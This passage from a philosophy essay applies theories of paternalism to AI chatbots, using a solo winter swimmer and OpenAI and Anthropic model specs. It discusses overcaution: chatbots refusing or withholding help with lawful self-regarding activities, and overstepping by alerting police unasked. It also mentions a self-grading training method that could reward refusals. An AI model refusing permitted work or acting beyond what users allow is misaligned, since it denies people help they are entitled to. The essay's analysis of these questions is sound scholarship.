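Feinberg's critics also doubt that so much can depend on where a choice falls on a scale. Conly points out that people don't pass at any identifiable moment from ignorant to informed, or from irrational to rational, and concludes that only the benefits and drawbacks of interfering can show when to interfere. That doesn't quite follow, since drivers need a speed limit even though it isn't a natural boundary either. Grill objects more precisely that saving someone's life is an overwhelming reason to stop them just below the threshold but counts for nothing just above it. If the person knew slightly more, a clearly right rescue could become clearly wrong.

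Grill advises antipaternalists to let a person's good count less as a reason to interfere the more voluntary the choice is. He also asks why adults need a threshold when people manage without one for young teenagers. Thirteen-year-olds have a real interest in running their own lives, and parents weigh it against the danger. If adults' freedom is more valuable, people could use the same method and give that freedom more weight. Feinberg might answer that courts and officials need a yes or no, and that adults are safer from meddling if nobody may redo the weighing in each case. But this defends the threshold on practical grounds, and Feinberg wanted a threshold that held in principle.

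*Hard and Soft Paternalism* (Hanna, 2018) concludes that most antipaternalists depend on the distinction between the two and that it is surprisingly difficult to draw. Cohen's *In Our Best Interest*, a review of Hanna's book defending paternalism, describes how the book uses one of Feinberg's own examples. Feinberg thought the state may not force motorcyclists to wear helmets, but may make them take a safety course and then decide for themselves. Hanna asks whether the rider's interest in staying alive justifies the course. If it does, a person's interests can justify imposing something on an unwilling adult, and Feinberg loses his objection to requiring helmets. If it doesn't, the course is hard paternalism, because it takes away the rider's freedom to decide the conditions under which they choose.

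Feinberg's best reply is that uninformed riders have not yet chosen the risk, and the course lets them choose it. This works for beginners, but not for a trauma nurse who has treated crash victims for ten years and still has to sit through the slides. Feinberg could tell her that the course is a small burden that makes sure other riders understand the risk, but he had refused to excuse seat-belt laws because they impose only a small burden.

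### The case for asking no questions

A hard antipaternalist would take the nurse's side, since she is competent and nobody is coercing her. Arneson, who once tried to defend something close to this view, argues that Feinberg dismisses it too quickly and that the comparison with sovereign states actually supports it. A nation may base its policies on delusions and ruin itself. Nobody thinks the United States could send troops into Mexico to stop Mexico's government from acting on a false theory. If states keep their sovereignty when they decide badly and in ignorance, it is unclear why a person should lose sovereignty for the same reasons.

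People may also value acting on impulse. The man racing his car through the fog may be one of them, and he will resent anyone who tells him that the impulse is not really his. Feinberg also cannot object that hard antipaternalism lets people come to harm, because, as Arneson notes, soft paternalism does too, provided they choose it voluntarily enough.

Feinberg can concede a good deal to the racer. In a passage that Ben-Moshe quotes, Feinberg described chosen actions as ones that express a person's "settled values and preferences." If impulsiveness is among the racer's settled values, a quick decision may represent him well, at least on a private track where he endangers nobody else. Feinberg can't concede as much about plain mistakes, like the arsenic on the eggs, because a person can swallow the wrong powder in a second, whereas a government has months and whole ministries to discover its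 error.

Having to prove one's competence can be insulting, whatever the result. In Cohen's account, Hanna answers that a paternalist can doubt that people will reliably be prudent without doubting their ability to decide how to live. Professors require adult students to hand in drafts, and pharmacists control adults' access to medicines, and neither practice seems to degrade anyone. And if doubting people's prudence were disrespectful, so would be doubting their justice, but every law against theft is based on that doubt. Feinberg could add that his presumption rests on what someone is about to do, so anyone who raised an axe over their own hand would face the same questions.

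That defense fails if some people face the questions more often than others. In the early 1970s Robert Perske, an American advocate for people with intellectual disabilities, wrote about the "dignity of risk," and the phrase became a principle of the disability-rights movement. Perske objected to caregivers who shielded people from the ordinary dangers of travel, work and love. People learn to handle risk partly by taking some, so those who are always protected may go on needing protection. Removing every chance of failure from someone's life also makes it less of an adult life.

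Cohen makes a similar argument about people in general. Someone may not want to fail and still prefer to be free to fail, because they think running their own life is part of what makes it good. Even a successful rescue then takes away something they value. *Against Paternalism*, a libertarian reply to Conly, likewise argues that respecting people means taking their rights and autonomy seriously, not only their welfare. Conly disputes the claim about learning because she thinks, following Aristotle, that people get better at choosing by making good choices, even under guidance.

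Feinberg could accept nearly all of the disability argument. On his view, someone with an intellectual disability who understands that the road is busy and wants to walk to work alone is choosing voluntarily and should be allowed to go. But a test of voluntariness protects them only if assessors judge the decision and ignore the diagnosis. If assessors can't do that, it may be less harmful to refuse to test at all, as the hard antipaternalist does.

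Outsiders also don't know what a risk is worth to the person who takes it. Feinberg therefore let them judge only how likely and how serious the harm is. Conly thinks they can do more, because people who don't face a temptation are better judges of whether giving in to it will get the tempted person what they want, and because unhappy people often keep doing what makes them unhappy. This is plausible for cigarettes and debt, where most people want roughly the same thing, but much less plausible for a swim across a freezing lake.

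### A crossing without the boat

The winter swimmer's friend can no longer bring the boat. The swimmer decides to cross alone at dawn and asks a chatbot to plan the route and timing. The swim is lawful, and the swimmer's messages are calm and clear.

A chatbot that followed hard antipaternalism would draw up the plan. It could mention that nobody will be there to help, as Mill's officer could shout a warning, but it would help whatever the swimmer replied. A soft paternalist chatbot would first check that the swimmer knows how quickly cold can disable someone swimming without a boat alongside, and might ask why the plan has changed. If the answers raised no doubt about whether the choice was voluntary enough, it would help as fully as before.

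A hard paternalist might want the chatbot to refuse and offer to plan a swim along the shore instead. In Arneson's terms, the good at stake is a life and the interference is slight, because the swimmer can still plan the crossing without the chatbot. But a refusal that is easy to get around can achieve less. Conly says that nudges give "the worst of both worlds," because they manipulate people and still leave them free to choose badly. A refusal also leaves the swimmer free to attempt the crossing, perhaps with a worse plan. A hard paternalist who considered these drawbacks might therefore have the chatbot help, and press for a bright float that a rescuer could see and a fixed time to turn back.

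All three might thus begin with much the same warning. They come apart when the swimmer has understood it and asks again.

### Agreeing in advance to be challenged

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose letting users decide beforehand how much resistance they want. Companies train chatbots partly by having people compare answers, then making the chatbot more likely to give the kind they prefer. This works for summaries and code, where success is immediately clear, but on questions about relationships, habits and hard decisions it rewards answers that please in the moment. Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to offer at least one opt-in mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being. Companies could measure regret, or progress toward users' goals, by asking follow-up questions days or weeks later.

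Users would pick a role for the model: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the model pushed back, it would briefly explain why, citing the evidence or the user's stated goals. It could start with a nudge, move to a direct challenge, and suggest outside help when the stakes were higher. The user could always overrule it or change its role.

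Prior consent matters because paternalism is usually defined as interference without consent. A swimmer who switched on the coach last month asked for arguments against rash plans, so the model is following instructions when it gives one. In Feinberg's theory, as Arneson explains, personal sovereignty includes the power to bind oneself, and a voluntary past choice may rightfully limit a present one. Anderson and colleagues don't need that power, because the swimmer can still overrule the coach and get the plan. Even a hard antipaternalist could accept such a mode. But agreeing to hear arguments doesn't cover being refused, still less being lied to. The antipaternalist would therefore object if the coach refused to step aside until morning, unless the swimmer had agreed to exactly that.

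The value of this consent also depends on how a company obtains it. Anderson and colleagues concede that an opt-in mode doesn't remove all paternalism, since defaults, labels and screen design can still steer people, and they want auditors to examine these. A model trained to reduce regret within a few weeks might also learn to discourage risky plans in general, because an injured swimmer has something definite to regret and one who stayed at home may not. Arneson's poor choosers may be the least likely to switch the coach on. A hard paternalist would see that as a reason to make it compulsory, but doing so would remove the consent that made it acceptable.

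### Facts that would move each view

Part of the disagreement depends on numbers that nobody has. As an illustration, imagine that 1,000 people ask a chatbot to plan a solo winter swim, and that 20 of them are making a mistake they would disown if they saw it. The chatbot refuses 80 percent of those 20, and wrongly refuses 10 percent of the other 980. It has then refused 16 people who were mistaken and 98 who were not. Someone who decides by costs and benefits would accept this policy if

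16 × benefit of each correct refusal > 98 × cost of each wrong one

so a correct refusal must do a little over six times as much good as a wrong one does harm. With a life on one side and a wasted evening on the other, that looks easy. But if only one in ten of the mistaken swimmers stays out of the water after a refusal, the average benefit falls to a tenth, and the ratio has to be about sixty to one. It rises again if wrong refusals send experienced swimmers out with worse plans.

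The error rate depends on what counts as an error. Conly would find far more than 20 mistaken people in the thousand, because she includes those who know the facts without grasping them. Feinberg would count only those whose choices were not voluntary enough, and a hard antipaternalist only those who were incompetent or under coercion. All three need a reliable judge, but Feinberg needs one most because his test requires the finest distinctions. If a chatbot could hardly tell which choices were voluntary, he would have no reason to let it treat people differently on that basis, though it could still warn everyone.

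Each view treats the burden of interfering differently. Conly weighs it, along with any resentment it causes, against the benefits. A soft paternalist can use it to choose between ways of checking, and will prefer one short question to a refusal. A hard antipaternalist thinks the 98 have a complaint that no benefit to the 16 can outweigh. Even with better figures, Arneson and Feinberg's followers would still disagree about a swimmer who understands the danger perfectly, wants to go anyway, and would stay at home if the chatbot declined to help.

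## Whether an AI's refusals, warnings and alerts are paternalistic

If a chatbot declines to plan a swim across a lake and the swimmer stays at home as a result, nobody has stopped the swimmer. Swimming in the lake is still legal, and the swimmer could have planned the route alone. The refusal may therefore not be paternalistic if paternalism means taking away some of a person's freedom, but it may be if paternalism means putting one's own judgment in place of someone else's.

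### Interference and substituted judgment

Gerald Dworkin (1972), in *Paternalism*, took paternalism to be roughly interference with people's liberty for reasons that concern only their own welfare, happiness, needs, interests or values. Most of his examples were laws, including one against swimming at a public beach when no lifeguard is on duty. He deliberately left out measures that restrict nobody. A government that gives people goods instead of cash because it expects them to misspend the cash may believe it knows better than they do, but it hasn't reduced their liberty. He also left out laws that make lenders state the true rate of interest, because he thought it would be a stretch to complain that borrowers had lost the liberty to borrow in ignorance.

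On this interference account, a chatbot's refusal resembles giving goods in place of cash, because the swimmer gets less than they asked for but is as free as before.

Seana Shiffrin (2000), in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation*, proposed a wider account. On her view, people act paternalistically when they substitute their own judgment or agency for someone else's, on a matter that is properly the other person's to control, because they think their own judgment is better or likely to be better. They can do this by declining to act. Suppose a woman won't drive a friend to an audition because she is sure that acting will make him miserable. She hardly interferes with his liberty, since he can still take the bus, but her refusal is paternalistic on Shiffrin's account because she substitutes her judgment for his about his own career.

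People can be within their rights and still be paternalistic. A driver who refuses a man a lift for his own good is being paternalistic, even though the car is hers and he has no claim to a lift. Nobody would call her paternalistic if she had refused because she was tired. Similarly, a company may be entitled to decide what its chatbot will help with, but a user may still have good reason to resent how it decided.

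The definition of paternalism used here is closer to Shiffrin's account than to Dworkin's essay because, like Shiffrin's, it depends on whose judgment prevails. Dworkin later moved in that direction, referring to interference with liberty *or autonomy* in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. But his original question still matters, because someone who loses an important option has a more serious complaint than someone who merely feels patronized.

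Both accounts depend on why someone acts, and it is unclear whether a chatbot has reasons in the required sense. The people who train it do, and some publish them. Here, a refusal counts as paternalistic if the chatbot's makers want it because they think it is better for the user.

### From a full answer to a phone call

A chatbot can respond to the swimmer in at least seven ways. The table applies if the chatbot's makers are concerned only with the swimmer's own good.

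| Response | Does it limit the swimmer's options? | Does it replace the swimmer's judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | No | No |
| Adding a warning | No | Not unless it continues after the swimmer has clearly understood |
| Asking a question | Only if some answers lead to a refusal | Only if some answers lead to a refusal |
| Withholding a detail | Yes, if the detail is hard to find elsewhere | Yes |
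| Refusing | Yes, if similar help is hard to find elsewhere | Yes |
| Urging professional help | Only if it takes the place of an answer | Only if it takes the place of an answer |
| Alerting another person | Yes, if that person can stop the swimmer | Yes |

Warnings are the easiest to defend, but they can still come too early or too often. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, includes some examples. In one, a user on a video call is working beneath scaffolding that looks ready to collapse, and the model should tell them to be careful. In another, the user walks away from a lit stove. The model should warn them once dark smoke rises from the pan, and OpenAI counts an earlier warning as a mistake.

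Withholding a detail can be worse than refusing, though it may seem gentler. The swimmer knows to look elsewhere if a chatbot refuses openly, but if it quietly leaves out how fast the arms weaken, to avoid giving a distressed person a number, the swimmer may think the plan is complete and rely on it. The omission then works like a benevolent lie. A chatbot that leaves something out for the user's own good should at least say so.

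Urging someone to see a professional is ordinary advice when it comes with an answer, but without one it is a politely worded refusal. In an example from OpenAI, a user sends a picture of their grip on a kitchen knife and asks whether they are chopping vegetables correctly. The model should point out that the grip looks loose. OpenAI marks a reply that only recommends professional guidance as one that "refuses to be helpful."

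An alert differs from all of these because it brings in somebody who may be able to use force. The swimmer can still go to the lake after a refusal, but if the AI calls the police, an officer may be waiting on the shore. The alert also reveals something private, which the swimmer can't undo by closing the chat. It is paternalistic on both accounts. That doesn't make it wrong, since a soft paternalist can defend it in the same way as the officer's grip on the bridge, but the defence needs much better evidence that the choice isn't voluntary enough.

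### What else is available

The effect of a refusal depends on what help the person can get elsewhere. Anyone can look up how long people survive in cold water, so a swimmer loses a minute or two if a chatbot won't answer. A plan that combines the forecast, the water temperature and the swimmer's previous times is much harder to replace. For a swimmer who can't afford a coach, or who reads only a language with little written about winter swimming, the chatbot may be the only source of a good plan.

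The number of companies with the same rule also matters. If one chatbot refuses a request, its maker can fairly point out that there are others, but that is not much help to the user if every leading chatbot refuses. OpenAI expects AI to become a foundational technology, "analogous to basic internet infrastructure," and gives this as its reason for imposing few rules that users can't change. When people depend on a service in this way, as they do on electricity, a company that withholds it for their own good leaves them little choice.

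Refusing to give information that is easy to find elsewhere burdens people little, but it also tends to protect them little, because anyone determined to go ahead will find it. OpenAI uses similar reasoning when it lets its models translate or reformat most risky material that a user supplies, because the user already has the material and the added risk is minimal. A refusal may still protect someone if a short delay is enough to change their decision.

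### Reasons to refuse that are not paternalistic

The danger to a rescue crew is one such reason, and complicity is another. OpenAI has its models calculate the volume of a spherical bomb one meter in radius for someone who just asks for it, but not for someone who adds that they want to build the bomb and need to buy enough explosives. The formula is in school geometry books, so the refusal hardly prevents anything. OpenAI reasons that helping after the user has revealed the plan would be "an implicit endorsement."

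Shiffrin used a similar idea to defend courts that refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts. Critics call this paternalistic because it seems to protect people from bargains they chose. Shiffrin answered that judges may refuse just because they are unwilling to help the stronger party exploit the weaker one, without thinking that the weaker party chose badly. A company could likewise accept that suicide is the person's own decision and still want no part in it.

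This reason is easy to misuse. Exploitation wrongs somebody, but the winter swimmer wrongs nobody, so it is hard to see what wrong a company would be complicit in by helping. One test is whether the chatbot's makers would be disappointed if the swimmer got an equally good plan from someone else. If they would, they were trying to keep the swimmer out of the water, not just to stay uninvolved themselves.

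Legal liability is a third reason. OpenAI lists protecting itself from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals for the Model Spec. Refusing in order to avoid a lawsuit is self-interested rather than paternalistic. But legislators or courts may have made the company liable so that it would protect users from themselves, in which case the paternalism comes from them. Dworkin called it "impure" paternalism when the law restricts some people for the benefit of others, as a ban on making cigarettes would restrict manufacturers for the benefit of smokers. He distinguished such a ban from stopping a factory from polluting the air, because smoking harms people only with their cooperation and they can choose not to smoke, whereas they can't easily avoid polluted air.

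A company may also limit a model's advice because it doubts the model. OpenAI tells its models to avoid advice that could cause immediate physical harm if wrong. Someone who smells gas in the kitchen should therefore get general suggestions, such as leaving and calling the gas supplier, rather than step-by-step instructions about windows, plugs and the main valve. On Shiffrin's account, this is nearly the opposite of paternalism, because it comes from a low opinion of the model's judgment rather than the user's. This reason for limiting advice weakens as models become more reliable.

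In practice these reasons come mixed together. Dworkin found it hard to give even one pure example of a paternalistic law. Rhode Island's Supreme Court upheld a motorcycle helmet law partly because injured riders might end up needing public support, an argument Dworkin considered very dubious. The best one can do is imagine a case without the non-paternalistic reasons. Suppose the solo swimmer endangers nobody else, the company is immune from lawsuits and the plan is accurate. If the chatbot's makers would still want it to refuse, and would mind if the swimmer found the plan elsewhere, their reason is paternalistic.

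### One rule for millions of people

Another reason for companies to refuse is that they can't judge users one by one. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model has information only from the current interaction, which rarely shows a user's full situation or intent, or what safeguards exist outside the conversation. Specific rules replace many separate judgment calls, so similar requests get similar answers.

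Of the thousand people who want to plan a solo winter swim, twenty are making a mistake they would disown. A company that can't tell them apart has its chatbot refuse everyone. This is soft paternalism toward the twenty, because it protects them from a choice that isn't voluntary enough. The other 980 are competent adults making voluntary choices. Refusing them isn't hard paternalism, which means protecting people from such choices, because the company denies them a plan only to make the twenty safer.

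They are like an adult struggling with a childproof cap. The manufacturer has no way of making a cap that only children find difficult, and doesn't suppose that the adult will swallow the whole bottle. In Dworkin's terms the rule is impure paternalism, at least toward the people it burdens without benefiting. He suggested that such restrictions may need stronger reasons than usual, because these people don't have the consolation of being restricted for their own good.

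The rule becomes hard paternalism if the company would keep it even after finding a reliable way to tell the two groups apart, because it would then be refusing people it knew were choosing voluntarily. A similar problem arises when a user offers strong evidence. If the swimmer has described fifteen winters of experience, a friend's boat and a time for turning back, the company can no longer say it knows nothing about them. It could fairly reply that anyone could type the same details, but then it should be willing to say what evidence would be enough.

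A rule can avoid hard paternalism and still be unfair. A childproof cap costs an adult a few seconds, but a refusal is like a bottle that doesn't open. Mill drew much the same line when he accepted warning labels on poisons and rejected a doctor's certificate for every sale. Dworkin suggested, adapting the familiar maxim about criminal trials, that it is "better two men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty." Taken literally, that gives an upper limit. Refusing all thousand swimmers prevents at most twenty disasters, which would justify at most ten unjust deprivations of liberty. Since the rule imposes 980 wrong refusals, each would have to count for no more than about

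10 / 980 ≈ 1/98

of an unjust deprivation. A refusal that costs someone two minutes may well be that minor. Losing the only good plan they could have had probably isn't.

The 980 may also have something to gain, because someone who is thinking clearly this winter may not be next winter, after a divorce or a bad diagnosis. Dworkin proposed judging paternalistic laws by asking what fully rational people would accept in advance as a kind of "social insurance" against their own lapses, especially where a decision is dangerous and can't be reversed. He thought they would accept trivial restrictions more readily than ones that closed off an activity central to someone's life. On that test, experienced swimmers might agree to a chatbot that always asked who else would be at the lake, but probably not to one that never helped. Dworkin also warned that arguments about what rational people would accept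 can conceal disagreements about values. People who dislike cold water, for example, are likely to find the refusal more rational.

He added that if the state can achieve its purpose without restricting liberty, it must do so, even at great expense or inconvenience. Although a company isn't a state, a similar principle would require it to try a warning or a question before refusing everyone. It could also set different rules for recognizable groups, as OpenAI does by adding safeguards for users under 18.

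### OpenAI's rules of October 2025

The Model Spec dated October 27, 2025 ranks OpenAI's instructions to its models by authority. Neither users nor outside developers can change the highest, called root rules. The model may set aside the lowest, called guidelines, when the context suggests that a user wants something else. OpenAI puts as many instructions as it can at this lowest level, partly to "avoid being paternalistic." OpenAI seems to use the word to mean substituting its judgment for the user's, since it wants to avoid holding users to preferences they don't share.

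OpenAI's ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm is a root rule. A user who asks for painless ways to commit suicide should get sympathy and a crisis line, but no methods. The same applies when the context strongly suggests a credible risk to the user's life, even if they haven't mentioned suicide, as when someone who has just lost a job asks where to buy a rope. Users can't get around the ban by showing that they are competent, and Feinberg's test doesn't allow such a permanent refusal. The ban still isn't necessarily hard paternalism, because OpenAI might believe that a chatbot could never verify that a user was competent to make this choice, or might not want to assist in a suicide whoever chose it.

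The ban is also narrower than it may look, because it covers only self-harm, not everything that might hurt the user. For dangerous activities, OpenAI tells the model to consider the level of risk and how much skill the user needs to manage it, as with a first-time chainsaw user. The winter swimmer falls under this guidance. Treating the two cases separately follows Feinberg's distinction between intending harm and risking it. The distinction is less helpful for someone who wants to go without food and hide it from others, since that person may be doing both.

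One of the Spec's examples is about a user who may be manic. After two nights without sleep, the user feels incredible and close to universal truths, and wants the cheapest direct flights to Iceland tomorrow, to see the Northern Lights and "connect the final dots." In the approved reply, the model remarks on the lack of sleep, suggests rest and encourages the user to talk to a mental-health professional or someone they trust, but doesn't list any flights.

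This is recognizably soft paternalism. The model responds to signs that the choice may not be voluntary, such as sleeplessness and possible mania, and doesn't suggest that Iceland is a foolish place to visit. But Feinberg also required the choice to be dangerous, and looking up flights commits the user to nothing. Even buying a ticket risks only money. In OpenAI's defense, a manic episode can lead quickly to ruinous spending or worse, and a sudden flight abroad would take the user away from anyone who might notice the episode. A reply closer to Feinberg's test would openly postpone the search until the user had slept, or would list the flights while expressing concern and pointing out which tickets were refundable.

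The reply that OpenAI rejects doesn't show whether this would be acceptable. In it, the model congratulates the user on having so much energy, suggests using it immediately and lists the flights. Almost anyone would object to the congratulations, so it is unclear how much is wrong with listing the flights.

### Acting without being asked

OpenAI also gives an example of an alert, in which a frightened user reports that someone is hanging around outside their home late at night and won't leave. The model should tell the user to call the emergency services. OpenAI labels the reply "overstepping" if the model instead announces that it is contacting the police for them.

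The danger here comes from a stranger, so this isn't a self-regarding risk, and the user would probably welcome the police. The model oversteps even so, but that doesn't prove it must never call anyone about a user who objects, because the frightened user can call for help and OpenAI may want to leave that choice to them. Somebody in a suicidal crisis may be unable or unwilling to ask for help, which strengthens the case for an alert as much as their objection weakens it. The example shows that OpenAI doesn't want its models to take over a decision the user is able to make, but not what the models should do when that ability is in doubt.

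There is some evidence that people mind this kind of initiative. In *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, Mihale-Wilson (2025) studied how 305 participants responded to AI assistants that took varying degrees of initiative in 23 everyday scenarios. The participants broadly accepted what Mihale-Wilson calls "soft paternalism" but consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own.

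Mihale-Wilson appears to use "soft" differently from Feinberg. The study contrasts soft paternalism with fully autonomous action, a difference in how much the assistant does, whereas Feinberg's distinction depends on how voluntary the person's choice is. A reminder to a clear-headed user would presumably count as soft in the study, but an unrequested call that saved a delirious user would not. The results therefore don't show that people accept being stopped when their judgment fails, still less in matters of life and death. They do suggest users care about the difference between a suggestion and an action. Participants resisted autonomous actions even though they didn't always think these reduced their autonomy. Shiffrin's account offers one explanation, since people can dislike having someone else decide for them even when they lose nothing by it.

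### The rule against asking about intent

Another of OpenAI's rules seems to forbid what Feinberg recommended. When a user's intent is unclear and nothing else rules out the request, the model should typically assume the best and help. It should never ask users to clarify their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. The model would therefore break this rule if it asked the person who wanted the volume of a bomb whether they mean to build it.

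This rule makes sense in the part of the Spec on illicit behavior, where it appears. If a model asks about intent, someone planning a crime will lie and everyone else will feel accused. But that doesn't rule out asking the swimmer about the boat, since that question is about circumstances, not intent. The answer is useful even if the model is going to help either way, because a route for a lone swimmer should stay closer to the shore. People planning something dangerous to themselves also have less reason to lie than criminals do, at least until they learn that the model will withhold the plan if they give the wrong answer.

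That last point is a reason to be careful in extending Feinberg's temporary intervention to a chatbot. A question tests voluntariness best when people don't know it is a test, but a chatbot that hides the purpose of its questions is managing its users instead of talking to them. It would be more honest to ask openly, as a friend would, and accept that some people will lie.

### Explaining the risk, then respecting the choice

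OpenAI replaced these rules with a new version on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new version as a reorganization around five values. One is facilitating human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

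The new version is very close to Shiffrin's account. OpenAI warns, in a passage quoted in the commentator Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse." The model may point out consequences that the user has overlooked, or suggest that they might regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made. This rules out much of what Ben-Moshe called internal paternalism, at least when a chatbot practices it without the user's agreement. Mowshowitz summarizes the position as telling people when they are being foolish and then letting them go ahead.

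Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, applies a similar idea to self-regarding risk. When someone wants help with a legal activity that is dangerous only to themselves, the model should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favor autonomy. In practice, that means explaining the risk and then respecting the person's choice. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) bases its model spec partly on this constitution and uses that spec to have a model improve its own training.

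Under the principle, the chatbot should tell the solo swimmer what cold does to someone without a boat alongside, and then help. The sleepless user is a harder case because an explanation can correct ignorance but not mania. A model that explained the risk of impulsive travel and then booked the flight would be following hard antipaternalism, or something even more permissive if the user was no longer competent. Feinberg could accept the principle only if it also required the choice to be voluntary enough to deserve respect. OpenAI's 2025 example has the opposite fault, because it addresses what may undermine voluntariness but does not specify when the user may have the flights.

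Zhang and colleagues' method is one way to teach such a condition. Their model wrote its own training exercises in pairs, which differed in one fact that changed the right response, such as whether someone had given permission. In a pair about the lake, the swimmer could have fifteen winters of experience in both versions but have gone two nights without sleep in one of them. The model also wrote criteria for grading the answers to each exercise. On a test of how far models carry out harmful requests, where lower is better, the original model scored 22.6. Rewarding it only for following the general spec raised the score to 26.7, while adding the specific criteria lowered it to 14.9.

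That test concerned harmful requests in general, not risks to the user, so it doesn't show that a model trained this way would treat the swimmer well. It does suggest that a sentence about respecting people's choices won't achieve much without worked cases. The cases also have to be difficult. Mowshowitz complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of OpenAI's new examples, so they teach little about hard cases. Another difficulty is that, in Zhang and colleagues' method, one model writes the exercises, answers them and grades the answers. If it already treated every dangerous hobby as a reason to refuse, it could write that into the criteria and reward itself for refusing.

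## Whether asking for more voluntariness at higher stakes is hard paternalism

Under Feinberg's variable standard, a casual yes may be voluntary enough for a haircut but not for a solo swim across a winter lake, because the swim could be fatal. Some critics think this rule undermines his opposition to hard paternalism. If the danger to a person raises the standard their choice must meet, then concern for their welfare seems to help decide whether they may choose at all.

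The dispute has gone furthest in medical ethics, where the rule is known as a sliding scale of competence. *Paternalism and Voluntariness* (Callahan, 1986) argues that it is a mistake to treat competence and voluntariness as equivalent. A competent patient may agree to an operation only because her husband has threatened her. But both raise the question of why the harm that may follow from a choice should affect how well the person must be able to choose.

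### Buchanan and Brock's charge

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, in *Deciding for Others* (1986), accept that the scale is a compromise and recommend it because it balances self-determination and well-being better than a fixed standard would. A high standard for every decision would take trivial choices away from people who can manage them, while a low one would leave confused patients to suffer for their mistakes. Buchanan and Brock would therefore give up some of the patient's self-determination in return for more protection as the expected harm rises.

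They contend that Feinberg's scale does the same, although he claims to put self-determination first. He can't easily dismiss this objection. In *Personal Sovereignty and Its Boundaries*, a chapter of *Harm to Self*, Feinberg discusses the view that one should weigh a person's right to decide against their good whenever the two conflict. He classes it as "a form of hard legal paternalism," because it treats protecting people from their own voluntary choices as a reason for a criminal law. If his scale really balances the two, he is a hard paternalist by his own classification. Pope similarly complains that Feinberg stretched soft paternalism to cover restrictions that are really hard paternalism.

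Feinberg anticipated this objection and replied that soft paternalists want to prevent harm that people have not truly chosen to suffer or to risk, so they must care how large the harm is. Someone who spreads cherry jam on toast, thinking it is strawberry, is as mistaken about their food as someone who unknowingly shakes arsenic over their eggs. But nobody should interfere with the first person, because that mistake does no harm.

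Feinberg let the gravity and probability of the harm raise the standard, but not an onlooker's low opinion of the person's goal. If there is a safer way to the same goal, others should point it out, since the person may not know about it. But someone who has heard about the sheltered bay and still prefers the open lake, for reasons they can't fully explain, must be free to go, unless the preference is so bizarre that it suggests insanity. Feinberg's official doesn't have to decide what the crossing is worth, as someone balancing the swimmer's welfare against their liberty would.

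This answer works for complete mistakes like the arsenic, but less well for partly voluntary choices. Suppose a mildly depressed man understands all the facts. On Feinberg's scale, his choice may be voluntary enough for a haircut but not for an amputation, although his state of mind is the same in both cases. Wanting to prevent unchosen harm doesn't explain why the decision about the amputation counts as less his own than the decision about the haircut.

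### Competent to accept but not to refuse

Under this scale, a patient can be competent to consent to a treatment but not to refuse it, an odd consequence that Buchanan and Brock accept. Suppose a feverish woman has an infection that will probably kill her unless she takes a safe antibiotic, which will almost certainly cure it. She follows the main points of her doctor's explanation but keeps losing track. Say her ability to decide is 5 out of 10. Taking the drug risks very little, so her doctor might require only a 3 for her to consent, and she passes. Refusing it risks death, so the doctor might require an 8, and she fails.

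Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications on the sliding scale and found that critics and defenders discussed the asymmetry between accepting and refusing treatment more than any other argument. One objection is that the patient needs the same information whether she accepts or refuses. Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, treat the two as decisions of the same kind, so a person competent to make one is competent to make the other. Another objection is that the doctor will give the patient the drug whatever she says, which makes asking for her consent look like a pretense.

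den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, traces the problem to the nature of authority. When a government has authority over the roads, drivers must keep to whichever side it picks. Similarly, a patient with authority over her treatment can settle the matter either way. If the woman can't validly refuse the antibiotic, she can't validly accept it either, and someone else has to consent for her.

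Brock defended the asymmetry by arguing that people who accept and people who refuse must reason differently, since they reach different conclusions. Even if they do, that doesn't show that refusing takes more ability. A better defense is that doctors usually recommend what is good for their patients, so a refusal gives them a reason to check the patient's ability, and an acceptance normally doesn't. Den Hartogh compares this to arithmetic, where a right answer suggests that someone can do the sum and a wrong one raises doubts. Testing every patient who agreed with the doctor would also be far more intrusive. But once the doctor has tested the woman, the result must apply whether she accepts or refuses.

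A sliding scale can meet this condition. As den Hartogh points out, the risks are part of the task the patient faces. Choosing between a cure and probable death is a high-stakes task whichever option she prefers, so the doctor could require an 8 for either answer, and a 3 for a choice between two equally good antibiotics. The asymmetry is therefore an objection to only one version of the scale, which Feinberg doesn't need. A chatbot can question a swimmer who wants to cross the lake and leave alone one who decides to stay at home, even if both are equally drunk, because an unreliable decision to stay at home does no harm.

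### The same scale with different priorities

The legal scholar Robert Schopp argues that a legal rule can use a variable scale and still give self-determination categorical priority over well-being. Laws guide practical decisions and express a society's moral priorities. One has to look at both functions, not just the scale, to tell whether a law treats self-determination as one value to be balanced against others.

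Two legislators could vote for the same sliding scale for different reasons, one because it seems a fair trade between freedom and health, and the other because it helps avoid mistaking confusion for a decision. Suppose a study later shows that patients who passed the test and refused treatment mostly died early, although they had understood exactly what they were doing. The first legislator now has a reason to raise the standard, because the freedom to refuse is harming patients' health more than expected. The second doesn't, because the study found nothing wrong with how the patients decided. The two would also disagree about a patient who scores 10 and refuses a lifesaving drug for a reason everyone else finds trivial. The first might wish the scale went higher, but the second would have to let the patient refuse.

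Schopp's reply shows that Feinberg's position is consistent, but it doesn't guarantee that the priority protects anyone. Several critics, including den Hartogh, object that a variable standard turns the ban on hard paternalism into a tautology. If officials count every reason for overruling a patient when they decide whether she is "competent," it is trivially true that they never overrule competent patients. According to Berens and Kim, Brock replied that his view would be empty in this way only if he had offered no other criteria for incompetence. Roberts (2018) even regards a risk-sensitive test as a defense against paternalism, because anyone who passes it gains a right to be left alone. That is true as long as officials set the standard beforehand and people can meet it.

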